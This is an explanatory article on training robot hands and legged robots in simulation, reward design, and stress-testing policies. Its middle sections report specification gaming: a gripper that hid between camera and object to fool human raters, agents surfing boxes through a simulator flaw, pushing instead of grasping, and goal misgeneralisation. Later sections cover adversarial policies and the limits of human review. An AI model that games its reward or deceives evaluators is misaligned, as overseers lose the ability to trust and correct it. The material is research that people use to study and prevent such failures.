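They therefore used a conventional controller to bring the hand close to the object and trained three policies to grasp it from above, from the side, and from the side under a low ceiling. They then trained a single policy to copy the whole sequence from simulated camera and laser-scanner readings in 8,192 scenes.

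Yang and colleagues tested the robot without further training in 24 real scenes, including shelves, drawers and fridges. It made 1,800 attempts, with 25 objects per scene and three orientations per object. It lifted the object at least 10 cm without a collision in 91% of attempts. It did worse on shelves, where reaching from the side can knock an object over.

Simulated scores can be misleading. In this project, a policy trained on complete 3D shapes succeeded 94.4% of the time in simulation but never on the robot. The final policy, trained on partial views that left out surfaces a real sensor cannot detect, scored 92.4% in simulation and 91.1% on the robot.

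A robot can lift an object without controlling how hard it squeezes, but *Closing the Reality Gap* trains a five-fingered hand with 12 motors, the XHand, to grip with a commanded strength. Like most robot hands, the XHand has no torque sensors in its joints. The researchers measured how motor current relates to torque when the hand is nearly still, and used that relationship to estimate torque on the robot. They simulated touch quickly by covering the fingers with virtual points and calculating each point's distance from the object.

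During training, the simulated hand hung upside down and had to catch objects moving towards its palm. This spared the policy a long search for ways to pick them up from a table. The reward for each touching finger except the thumb included

exp(−(F − F_target)² / (2σ²))

where F is the finger's force and σ sets the tolerance. A force one σ from the target earns 61% of the maximum, and a force two σ away earns 14%. The thumb presses against the other four fingers, so its force only had to stay within a broad range. The policy ran on the real hand without further training, and the researchers describe this as the first controllable grasping with a multi-fingered hand trained entirely in simulation.

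### Using tools and fitting parts together

To use a hammer, a robot has to lift it by the handle, turn it in the hand and keep hold of it during the blow. Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026), in *SimToolReal*, treat every such task as moving a tool through a series of poses. They trained one policy on simulated tools, each made of a simple handle and head with random sizes and densities. The robot, a Sharpa hand on an arm, had to pick up each tool and move it to random poses. Once it held the tool, the main reward was

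max(d* − d, 0) + B · 1[d < ε]

Here d is the tool's distance from the target pose, d* is the smallest distance reached so far, and B is a bonus for coming within the tolerance ε. Once the tool has been 5 cm from the target, only moving it closer than 5 cm earns more reward, so moving it back to 8 cm and returning it to 5 cm earns nothing.

A person gives the robot a real task by filming themselves using the tool. Software extracts the tool's poses from the video, and the robot follows them without further training. Kedia and colleagues prepared the policy for this by adding delays, random pushes and errors in the tool's position during simulation.

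In 120 trials, the robot attempted each of 24 tasks five times and was scored on the share of poses that the tool reached to within 2 cm. It did best with erasers because it hardly had to turn them in its hand. Thin and heavy tools were harder, and screwdrivers were the hardest. Of the failures, 43.7% happened because the vision software lost track of the tool, 34.5% because the hand dropped it, and 18.2% because the hand did not turn it far enough. Better finger control would therefore prevent only some of these failures.

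The measure also leaves out whether the tool had its intended effect. A robot could move a hammer through every pose without driving in the nail, and Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee success in tasks that need a lot of force.

In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a robot learns assembly by first practising moving general objects to varied goals, then training on specific parts from their design files. The initial practice helps most when it forces the robot to turn objects with its fingers instead of holding them in a fixed grip and moving its arm. Researchers have also used simulation for two-handed assembly with touch sensors, according to *Closing the Reality Gap*.

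### Repairing a finger skill by hand

A simulation-trained policy may coordinate the fingers well and still fail because of one badly timed contact. In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) trained the XHand in simulation to flip flat objects by 90° and to turn screwdrivers. On the real hand, the policies flipped a block in 4 of 25 trials and a phone in 3 of 25. They turned three screwdrivers an average of 26% of the way round. The fingers moved in a useful pattern, but they sometimes let go at the wrong moment, touched the wrong place or pressed too weakly.

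A person then corrected only the fingers that failed:

1. The operator selects a finger, which makes its motors yield to a push. The policy continues to control the other fingers.
2. The operator moves the selected finger by hand while the program records all the joint angles and fingertip forces.
3. The program calculates which motor commands would have produced the same movement and force.
4. A new policy learns to copy the successful attempts, with fingertip force as an additional input.

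The third step is necessary because a finger with spring-like joint control presses on an object only if its target angle lies beyond the point where the object stops it. The program therefore calculates

target angles = measured angles + K⁻¹ Jᵀ f

where f is the fingertip force, Jᵀ converts it into joint torques, and K is the assumed stiffness of the joints. For example, if the force produces 0.1 newton-metres at a joint with a stiffness of 2 newton-metres per radian, the target lies 0.05 radians, or about 3°, beyond the measured angle.

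The new policies flipped the block in 20 of 25 trials and the phone in 23 of 25, and turned the screwdrivers 95.3% of the way on average. For 30 successful block flips, the operator guided the thumb for a total of 2.4 minutes, while guiding the fingers by hand throughout took 13.2 minutes. These times exclude failed attempts and resets.

In a smaller test with ten trials per version, the full method flipped the block nine times, compared with four for a policy that copied only the movements. This suggests that forces mattered as well as finger positions.

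Each repaired policy was trained and tested on the same single object. The results are good evidence that a few minutes of correction can repair a skill for a known object, but not that the repair works for other objects. Li and colleagues warn that the new policies may be more sensitive than the originals to unfamiliar conditions.

### Touch, soft objects and tight fits

Many touch sensors have a soft surface that deforms on contact. Calculating this deformation in detail is too slow for thousands of simulated hands, so *Closing the Reality Gap* uses distances instead. A distance can show how deeply a point presses into an object, but not how far the surface stretches sideways, which can warn of a slip. Real sensors also have errors. In ReDex, the magnetic sensors' readings drifted over time, and the program could not distinguish this drift from a change in force.

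A policy may not need detailed touch readings. Each fingertip in ReDex has 120 sensing points, but a policy that received only the total force on each fingertip succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for one that received all the separate readings. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, simulating the total force accurately may be more useful than simulating every point.

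Soft objects are difficult for another reason, which is that they change shape. Six numbers describe a rigid object's position and orientation, but for a sponge or cloth the simulator also has to calculate how each part pulls on its neighbours. Kedia and colleagues' policy receives only a position and orientation, so it cannot track scissors opening and closing, let alone a cloth. Yang and colleagues' robot did pick up soft toys, because the way they changed shape in the hand did not matter much for simple grasping.

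Small errors can determine whether an assembly task succeeds. If a peg has 0.1 mm of space around it, a simulator in which surfaces can overlap by a similar amount may let through a peg that would jam in reality. The robot also has to know where the peg is. Lin and colleagues accepted orientation errors of up to 10°, which would move the tip of a 30 mm peg by about 5 mm. A robot with errors this large would have to find the hole by touch, so its success would also depend on how well touch was simulated.

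### Why hands have lagged behind legs

Policies trained in simulation already control walking robots in industry, according to *Closing the Reality Gap*. A walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, and Lee and colleagues found with the ANYmal robot that a policy trained on rigid simulated ground can cope with mud and snow. But a hand touches an object in many places at once, and the next object may differ in weight, shape and softness.

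Real data is also easier to collect with legged robots than with robot hands. A legged robot that stumbles can often recover and keep walking, but a hand that drops an object usually needs help getting it back. The fingers also hide the object, so the recordings may not show where it was.

Hardware has been another obstacle. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, the Shadow Hand that OpenAI used costs more than $100,000, while a newer hand with 22 motorised joints sells for about $6,500. Hands with a motor at each joint are also easier to simulate, according to the survey, than hands with tendons, which stretch and rub. More groups can now afford to test policies on real hands, but cheaper hands do not solve the problems of touch and contact.

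### What simulation and demonstrations each supply

Most current general-purpose manipulation models learn mainly from demonstrations. Many are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot commands. Their training data come from people steering robots, wearing gloves with sensors or filming their own hands. These recordings contain real objects and contact, and they show the task, so nobody has to write a reward function.

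Fine finger work is hard to demonstrate, however. Kedia and colleagues point out that human and robot hands move differently and a person steering a robot hand feels little or nothing of what it touches. *Play2Perfect* notes that most imitation learning has therefore focused on picking up and placing objects, which needs less precision.

More recordings do not automatically solve this, because how closely they match the robot seems to matter as well as how many there are. The survey cites a project in which 10,000 hours of glove data worked better than 2 million hours of web video. In another, a policy did worse when trained on five times as much human data as robot data than when trained on twice as much.

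Training in simulation gives a policy practice that demonstrations don't. The policy can drop an object thousands of times, learn to recover, and find finger movements that suit the robot's own hand. But its designers have to specify the goal and model contact well enough. Simulation and demonstrations also combine well. In SimToolReal, the goal comes from a human video, and the policy learns the finger skill in simulation. Liu, Wang and Yi used their rotation policy to help a person steer a robot hand through tasks with screwdrivers and knives.

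Developers also refine pretrained models by reinforcement learning in simulation. A model that has learned from demonstrations already succeeds some of the time, so a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure can be enough. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward r with the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

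If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, there are no successes to compare with the failures, so the model has to learn from demonstrations first. The refined model may also depart from those demonstrations. In the SimpleVLA-RL project, for instance, a model learned to push an object even though its demonstrations showed the object being picked up.

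### Why the success rates do not form a ranking

| Researchers | Hand | Hardware test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Sharpa Wave, 22 joints | 10 trials with the same three targets | All three targets reached | 8 of 10 |
| Yang and colleagues | LEAP Hand on a wheeled robot | 1,800 attempts in 24 scenes | Object lifted 10 cm without a collision | 91% |
| Kedia and colleagues | Sharpa hand on an arm, 29 joints in total | 120 trials with 12 tools | Share of poses reached within 2 cm | Best with erasers, worst with screwdrivers |
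| Li and colleagues | XHand, 12 joints | 50 flips of two objects | 90° turn and a stable grip | 43 of 50 |
| Li and colleagues | XHand, 12 joints | 75 trials with three screwdrivers | Average progress towards a full turn | 95.3% |

A progress score is usually higher than a success rate. If a hand completes four turns of a screwdriver and stops three-quarters of the way through a fifth, its average progress is 95%, but its success rate is 80%.

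Resets between attempts also affect success rates. Yang and colleagues scored each grasp separately, while Lin and colleagues' hand had to start its second and third movements from whatever grip it had ended up with. A hand with a 90% chance of reaching each target would reach three in a row only about 73% of the time, even if a poor grip never affected the next movement.

Simulated and real results may come from different tests, even within one project. Lin and colleagues' real hand reached 27 of its 30 planned targets (90%), compared with 59.5% in simulation, yet they report that the real hand still performs worse. The hardware trials repeated one sequence from one starting grip, while the simulated trials used varied grips and targets up to half a turn away.

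## Why do trained agents find behaviour that nobody intended?

Training favours whatever behaviour earns more reward, whether or not the designers had it in mind. Behaviour that satisfies the stated reward but not the designers' intention is called specification gaming. The OP3 agents that rolled to the ball instead of walking are an example. Not all surprising behaviour has the same cause, however, and the remedy depends on the cause:

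- The reward may pay for the wrong thing, in which case the designers have to change it.
- The simulated world may allow something its designers did not foresee. They then have to correct its rules or physics, and the reward can stay as it is.
- The agent may have found a legitimate solution that nobody thought of. The designers can keep it, or add a requirement they had left unstated.

### A player that never shoots

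Suppose a designer gives a simulated soccer robot 1 point for every step in which it touches the ball and 100 points for a goal, which ends play. The discount factor γ is 0.99. A robot that keeps touching the ball for ever has a return of

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

If the robot shoots instead, the ball takes 50 steps to reach the goal and the robot earns nothing in the meantime. Its return is

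0.99⁵⁰ × 100 ≈ 60.5

The best policy under this reward is to stay with the ball and never shoot, and more training would only make the robot better at that. Even if it could dribble the ball into the goal in 50 steps, touching it all the way, it would earn 39.5 points for the touches and 60.5 for the goal. The total is 100, the same as for staying with the ball and never scoring.

Raising the value of a goal to 1,000 points makes the shot worth 605 and solves the problem here. But the right value depends on how often the robot can collect the smaller reward, which the designer may not know in advance.

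*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) recounts a similar story from robot soccer. The designers rewarded the robot for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. This is an anecdote, not a controlled experiment, but the arithmetic above explains how it could happen.

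### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Ng and his co-authors also proved that designers can reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that expresses how promising it is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a game that starts in state s₀, the discounted extra rewards add up to

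[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The robot's actions cannot change its starting state, so the extra reward changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not affect which policy is best.

In the soccer example, let Φ be 10 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 otherwise. The robot earns 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.9 points when it reaches the ball. It loses 0.1 points for each further step of contact (0.99 × 10 − 10) and 10 points when it loses contact. If it stays at the ball forever, its losses add up to 9.9 points after discounting. If it leaves after one step, it loses 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 points. Either way, the total is zero. The robot still receives an immediate reward for finding the ball, which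 helps it learn, but it gains nothing by vibrating.

If play ends at step T, the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), does not cancel, so the designer has to set the potential to zero then.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Many robot rewards don't have the safe form. The OP3 agent, for example, could have collected its reward for forward speed by walking in circles. At half a metre per second, this would have earned only 5 points even if it continued for ever, compared with 1,000 for a goal, so the term's small weight probably kept it harmless. OpenAI's reward for turning a block came close to the safe form because it was based on the reduction in the block's distance from its target.

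The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the original reward stays the best, so any mistake in that reward remains. It does not guarantee that training will find that policy.

### Holding a brick instead of stacking it

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. They therefore also rewarded the stages of the task.

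| Stage | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| First brick stacked on the second | 1.00 |

The full version of the reward also had two smooth terms. One rose from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the first brick, and the other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried that brick towards the second.

While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues ran into three unexpected failures. In one, the arm picked up the brick with a grip unsuitable for stacking. In another, it held the brick but did not stack it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. In the third, it flipped the brick over. The program had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm could presumably raise that point by flipping the brick instead of lifting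 it.

The flipped brick resulted from a wrong reward. When the agent held the brick instead of stacking it, the reward already favoured stacking, at least with the values in the table. Holding the brick for 100 steps earns 25 points. If the agent lost ten steps of reward by letting go, the finished stack would earn 90 points over the other 90 steps. But an agent that had never completed a stack would have experienced only the loss. The smooth terms helped by steadily increasing the reward as the arm carried the brick to the right place. Popov and colleagues' trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 simulated trials.

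The researchers also found a way to avoid rewarding the intermediate stages. They started each attempt at a random point in a run by a controller that could already do the task, so some attempts began with the brick nearly in place. Rewarding only the finished stack was then enough. This method leaves fewer rewards to get wrong, but it requires a working controller or a person who can demonstrate the task.

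### A gripper that only appeared to grasp

If a formula is hard to get right, people can judge the behaviour instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward from these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the network gives to the two clips, it predicts

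probability that the person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If R₁ is 2 points higher than R₂, for example, the predicted probability is 88%. The program adjusts the network until its predictions fit people's choices, and trains the policy to maximise the learned reward while people keep comparing new clips.

With 700 human comparisons, this method nearly matched training with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the developers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same movement, and that the formula produced a less elegant backflip.

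However, the learned reward depends on what people can see. In one task described by OpenAI, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward was the network's estimate of what people would approve of, and the trick fooled those people, so the behaviour did not require a mistake in a formula. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. The published evidence is a short animation, with no count of how often the trick occurred or how many people it fooled.

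Physical forces are even harder to see. The usual rewards for these simulated tasks include a penalty for large motor torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed it because people cannot see torque directly in a video. Leaving it out could be a serious problem for a physical robot, because kicks like those that broke the OP3's knee gears might look excellent in a two-second clip.

People also have to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The network had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the policy then maximised that part.

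### Surfing on boxes

A sensible reward can still lead to strange behaviour if the simulated world allows it. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The arena contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place.

At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team received this reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents lost 10 points if they went too far outside the play area, and no part of the reward depended directly on boxes or ramps.

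The teams then went through six stages:

1. The seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.
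5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and "surf" it to the shelter.
6. The hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Surfing was possible because they had defined movement so that an agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't standing on the ground. An agent holding on to the box beneath it could therefore move both itself and the box. A real robot standing on a box could not do this because it would have nothing to push against.

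The shelters and surfing earned the same reward but call for different responses. Building a shelter is a legitimate way to hide. Surfing depends on an unrealistic rule, and the natural fix is to let agents push themselves only when they are on the ground, not to change the reward, because the seekers are supposed to find the hiders. Baker and colleagues list surfing among several "small inaccuracies" that the agents exploited. In another case, hiders shielded themselves with boxes and ran away from the arena, despite a penalty for leaving.

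Some agents also took advantage of errors in the physics calculations. This is simulator exploitation, like the jittering feet that moved the Open Ant only in simulation. Surfing, by contrast, comes from a rule that the program carried out correctly, so a more accurate physics engine would not necessarily have removed it.

### Pushing instead of grasping

The earlier example of a model that learned to push comes from *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), which started with a vision-language-action model trained on demonstrations. One simulated task was to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot picked up the can, carried it and put it down. *SimpleVLA-RL* then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 if the can ended up in the right place and 0 otherwise.

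After this training, the model pushed the can across the table to the pot. It did the same in a task that involved placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", a shortcut by pushing. Imitation training favours grasping because every demonstration contains it, but the new reward was the same whether the model grasped or pushed. Pushing also avoids gripping and releasing the can, either of which can fail.

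Pushing the can seems to be a legitimate solution for this task, since the instruction was to move the can and the model moved it. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised the success rate for moving the can from 28.1% to 61.2%, but Li and colleagues do not report how much of the improvement came from pushing.

The same behaviour could cause an accident in a kitchen if the can were open or a glass stood in its path. Copying the demonstrations would have avoided some of these accidents without anyone mentioning them, because the person lifted the can. A reward that checks only the final position leaves out how the can should get there. Designers who care about spills or collisions can add a penalty for them, or reward the model for staying close to the demonstrations, but the second option may also prevent useful discoveries.

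Li and colleagues observed the pushing only in simulation. On two real robot arms, their method raised the average success rate from 17.5% to 38.5%, but on four other tasks. Those trials therefore do not show whether a real can would slide to the pot or tip over on the way.

### The right reward but the wrong goal

A policy can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. This is goal misgeneralisation, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes from a loss of skill. During training, the policy pursues a different goal that earns the same reward as the intended one. In a new situation where the two goals call for different behaviour, the policy skilfully pursues the wrong one.

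Suppose a soccer robot always attacks the east end of the pitch in training. A policy that tries to score in the opponent's goal and one that takes the ball east will earn the same reward. If the teams then change ends and the robot dribbles neatly past everyone to score in its own goal, it has kept its skill but learned the wrong objective. Slipping on an unfamiliar floor would instead be a loss of skill. The training reward would have penalised the own goal, but the robot now runs the policy without that reward, so nothing corrects it.

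*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if a policy plans ahead, better predictions of what its actions will do should reduce failures of skill but could make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the policy would pursue the wrong goal more competently. In the soccer example, better balance would lead the robot to score more own goals.

More varied training can help, but it has to include cases where the two goals require different behaviour. Randomising friction, mass and delays, as most robot projects do, does not teach a policy which end to attack. Even the right variation may be too rare to change what the policy learns. Suppose the teams change ends in 1% of simulated matches, and a policy that always goes east earns 100 points in ordinary matches and 0 in those. Its average is 99, only 1% below the best possible score, and training may never close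 such a small gap.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a different objective. A policy's regret in a given world is the difference between the best possible return there and the return the policy gets. Instead of maximising the average return, training tries to make the largest expected regret as small as possible:

minimise over policies π [ max over worlds μ ( V_best(μ) − V_π(μ) ) ]

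The policy that always goes east has a regret of 100 in matches where the teams have changed ends, however rare those matches are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it approximately minimises the maximum regret. In experiments with simple grid worlds, ordinary domain randomisation led to goal misgeneralisation, while methods based on regret were more robust. But these methods did not always find the policy with the smallest maximum regret, so the proof does not guarantee that they will prevent goal misgeneralisation in practice.

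Goal misgeneralisation is a plausible risk for robots, but there is very little evidence of it in physical robots, and nobody has measured how often it occurs. The 2021 experiments used grid worlds and Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, and the 2025 experiments used only grid worlds. Goal misgeneralisation would also be harder to identify on hardware. A robot that misses the goal may be aiming at the wrong place, or it may be kicking badly because the real ball behaves differently from the simulated one. To identify goal misgeneralisation, researchers would have to show that the robot reliably achieves something else.

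### Are these just ordinary bugs?

Engineers could reasonably regard most of these cases as ordinary bugs. Popov and colleagues noticed their failures while they were still designing the reward, and a few white lines exposed the gripper's trick. Haarnoja and colleagues added one penalty that largely stopped the OP3 from breaking its knees. Unexpected behaviour is common in any kind of programming, and a simulator lets engineers find it without risking hardware.

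People caught these failures because they were watching and the failures were visible. Anyone watching a video can see a robot flip a brick instead of lifting it. But the gripper fooled people even though they were watching. They also saw only a small part of what the agents did. DeepMind (2017) argues that human feedback lets people spot and correct undesired behaviour, and that they need to review only around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. This keeps the work manageable, but if the clips were chosen at random, a failure that happened ten times in training would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in any of them.

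Hide-and-seek shows that the timing of a check matters too. The unrealistic movement rule was there from the start, but the seekers took 380 million games to exploit it. Anyone reviewing the agents after 110 million games, when Baker and colleagues thought the last strategy had appeared, would have seen no surfing. Automatic measurements would not have made it obvious either, because surfing only slightly increased the movement of boxes and, as the researchers point out, a new skill does not necessarily change a team's reward. They expect that watching agents to judge their progress will become impractical as simulated worlds grow.

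Published examples cannot show how often such failures go unnoticed, because researchers can only publish the ones they find. The comparison with ordinary bugs works well for failures that are frequent, easy to see and harmless in simulation, but less well for rare failures and for quantities that a video does not show, such as the forces on the OP3's knees. Automatic checks can catch some of these failures, but a faulty check can let a bad policy through.

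## How can a policy's failures be found before deployment?

Most of the hardware tests described so far had between 10 and 50 trials. That is enough to reveal a common failure, but a rare one can easily go unseen. If a robot falls with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no falls in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that completes ten trials without falling could still have a fall rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A robot with that fall rate has about a 5% chance of completing ten trials without a fall. Ruling out lower rates takes many more trials.

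| Trials without a fall | Highest fall rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ruling out a 1% fall rate takes 299 trials if the robot never falls, and 473 if it falls once. If each trial lasts ten seconds, 299 trials take about 50 minutes and use at least five battery charges on an OP3, and somebody has to reset the robot each time.

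In the test by Haarnoja and colleagues, the OP3 got up and kicked the ball in all 50 attempts on the real pitch. It could still fail to do so about once in 17 attempts. It scored in 29 of those attempts (58%), compared with 35 of 50 (70%) in simulation. The 95% interval for the gap between two such rates extends on either side of the measured gap by about

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

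The margin of error here is 19 percentage points, so the measured gap of 12 points has an interval from about −7 to +31. The move to hardware may have caused no additional failures, or additional failures in almost a third of attempts. With the same two success rates, about 120 attempts each in simulation and on hardware would have been enough to exclude a gap of zero.

All these figures are valid only if the trials resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. For example, three hundred trials on fresh batteries would reveal little about how the robot performs when its battery is weak.

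### Opponents that win by lying down

Engineers can also search for conditions that make a policy fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using the simulated humanoids that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. They kept one player's policy, the victim, fixed and trained a new opponent, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing.

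Because the victim no longer learns, it is part of the adversary's environment, like the floor. This turns the two-player game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the adversary needs only to play against the victim, without access to the inside of its network. The adversary trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was less than 3% of the victim's own training.

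In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of 1,000 games, and the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary also won lying down in kick-and-defend, the penalty shoot-out.

In sumo, a player who falls loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had changed the rules to count a fall without contact as a loss, whereas Bansal and colleagues had counted it as a draw.

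An opponent on the ground is unusual, and the victims might have failed against anything unfamiliar. To check, the researchers tried opponents that stayed limp or moved at random. These won less than 1% of the time in the blocking game and in sumo, so unfamiliarity alone did not explain the result. The evidence is weaker for the penalty shoot-out, where such opponents won as much as 30 to 50% of games.

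The researchers then hid the opponent from the runner by replacing its observed position with a fixed, typical one.

| Opponent in the blocking game | Wins when the runner can see it | Wins when the runner cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

Hiding a normal blocker from the runner made the runner worse, but hiding the adversary made it almost unbeatable. This is strong evidence that the adversary won by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. The adversaries also produced patterns of activity in the victims' networks that were very different from those in normal games.

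In sumo, adversaries did much worse against four-legged ants than against humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the ant's simpler body, which gives an opponent fewer joint positions it can use to influence what the victim observes. Ants are also harder to knock over, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the simpler body.

Self-play had not exposed these weaknesses because the victims' training partners were all trying to play well, and none of them lay down. Ordinary testing would have missed them too. MIT Technology Review points out that developers test an image classifier on new pictures but usually test a reinforcement learning policy in the environment where it was trained. The experiments involved no physical robots. The method is more useful as a test than as an attack because it requires millions of games against the policy, which its own developers can play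 but a rival team rarely could.

### Making a walking robot fall

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, applied the same idea to the four-legged ANYmal, with disturbances in place of an opponent. They first tested a simple walking policy without cameras. In four standard tests, they pushed the simulated robot at random with forces of up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction, and it did not fall in 1,000 trials. By the calculation above, its fall rate under such pushes should be below about 0.3%. An adversary that chose the pushes under the same force limit made it fall every time.

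Both results are correct. The 0.3% applies to random pushes, and harmful sequences of pushes are so rare among random ones that none occurred in 1,000 trials.

The adversary lost a point for every step the robot stayed up. It earned smaller rewards for tilting and shaking the robot and for driving its motors past their limits. The researchers also penalised abrupt changes in the disturbances, because early adversaries switched between extreme values, which real disturbances rarely do. When they instead gave the adversary the walking reward with the sign reversed, it made the robot walk badly but did not make it fall.

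The second target was a policy that had controlled ANYmal in the DARPA underground competition and rarely failed in the field. This adversary could shift the robot's estimate of its own tilt by up to 3°, change the commanded speed by up to half a metre per second, and apply up to 15 newtons to the feet. No single disturbance made the simulated robot fall, but any two together did. A test that varies one condition at a time would have missed these failures. Handa and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in automatic domain randomisation when they trained their robot hand.

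In the test on the real ANYmal, the researchers altered only the robot's tilt readings and commands. With tilt errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance and they stopped the test before it hit the ground, but it stayed up when the errors were limited to 2°. The simulator had predicted both outcomes. Motion capture also showed that the robot's own tilt estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor, but the experiment did not measure how often such errors would coincide with a sequence of commands that would make it lose its balance.

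People are much worse than automated adversaries at finding these failures. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simple policy in simulation, using joysticks to push the robot and change its commands. Three succeeded. In their attempts, the robot stayed up for an average of 4 to 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds against an adversary with similarly limited information.

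The same approach works for robot hands and grippers if the search changes the object being handled. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) looks for small changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail at grasping, inserting a part or opening a drawer. It found severe failures that standard tests had missed, and the grasping and insertion failures also occurred on real robots.

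A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence than one that finds a failure, because it may have missed some. Shi and colleagues found that each of their adversaries tended to settle on a single kind of attack, even if the policy had other weaknesses. By changing the adversary's reward, they also found cases where the robot hit its own leg or overloaded a knee motor.

### Does training against an adversary help?

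Once an adversary has found a weakness, developers can train the policy against that adversary. Gleave and colleagues trained their runner against the adversary that lay on the ground, and the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%. But the runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents worked better, but the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from 48% before the retraining.

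The researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. Although the runners were now harder to confuse, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, by lying down where the runners would trip over them.

ANYmal's competition policy improved more when Shi and colleagues retrained it with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. A new adversary could not topple it, even with tilt errors of up to 5°, and the real robot also stayed up while an operator pushed it. It followed speed commands almost as accurately as before. However, the new adversary used the same kinds of disturbance as the old one. In a simpler experiment, where the first adversary could push from only one side, the next one succeeded by pushing from the other.

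Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, tested whether this kind of training helps a robot on real terrain. Their adversary disturbs the sensor readings and commands of a simulated Unitree G1, and it pays for every step in which it does so:

adversary's score = reward for destabilising the robot − λ × number of steps attacked

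The penalty λ makes the adversary save its attacks for when the robot is vulnerable, such as when it moves from flat ground to stairs. Constant attacks made the policy too cautious, so it performed worse when nothing disturbed it. Zhang and colleagues compared their policy with one trained by domain randomisation, which applied disturbances of the same kinds and sizes at random. They ran 20 trials of each policy per terrain on the real robot.

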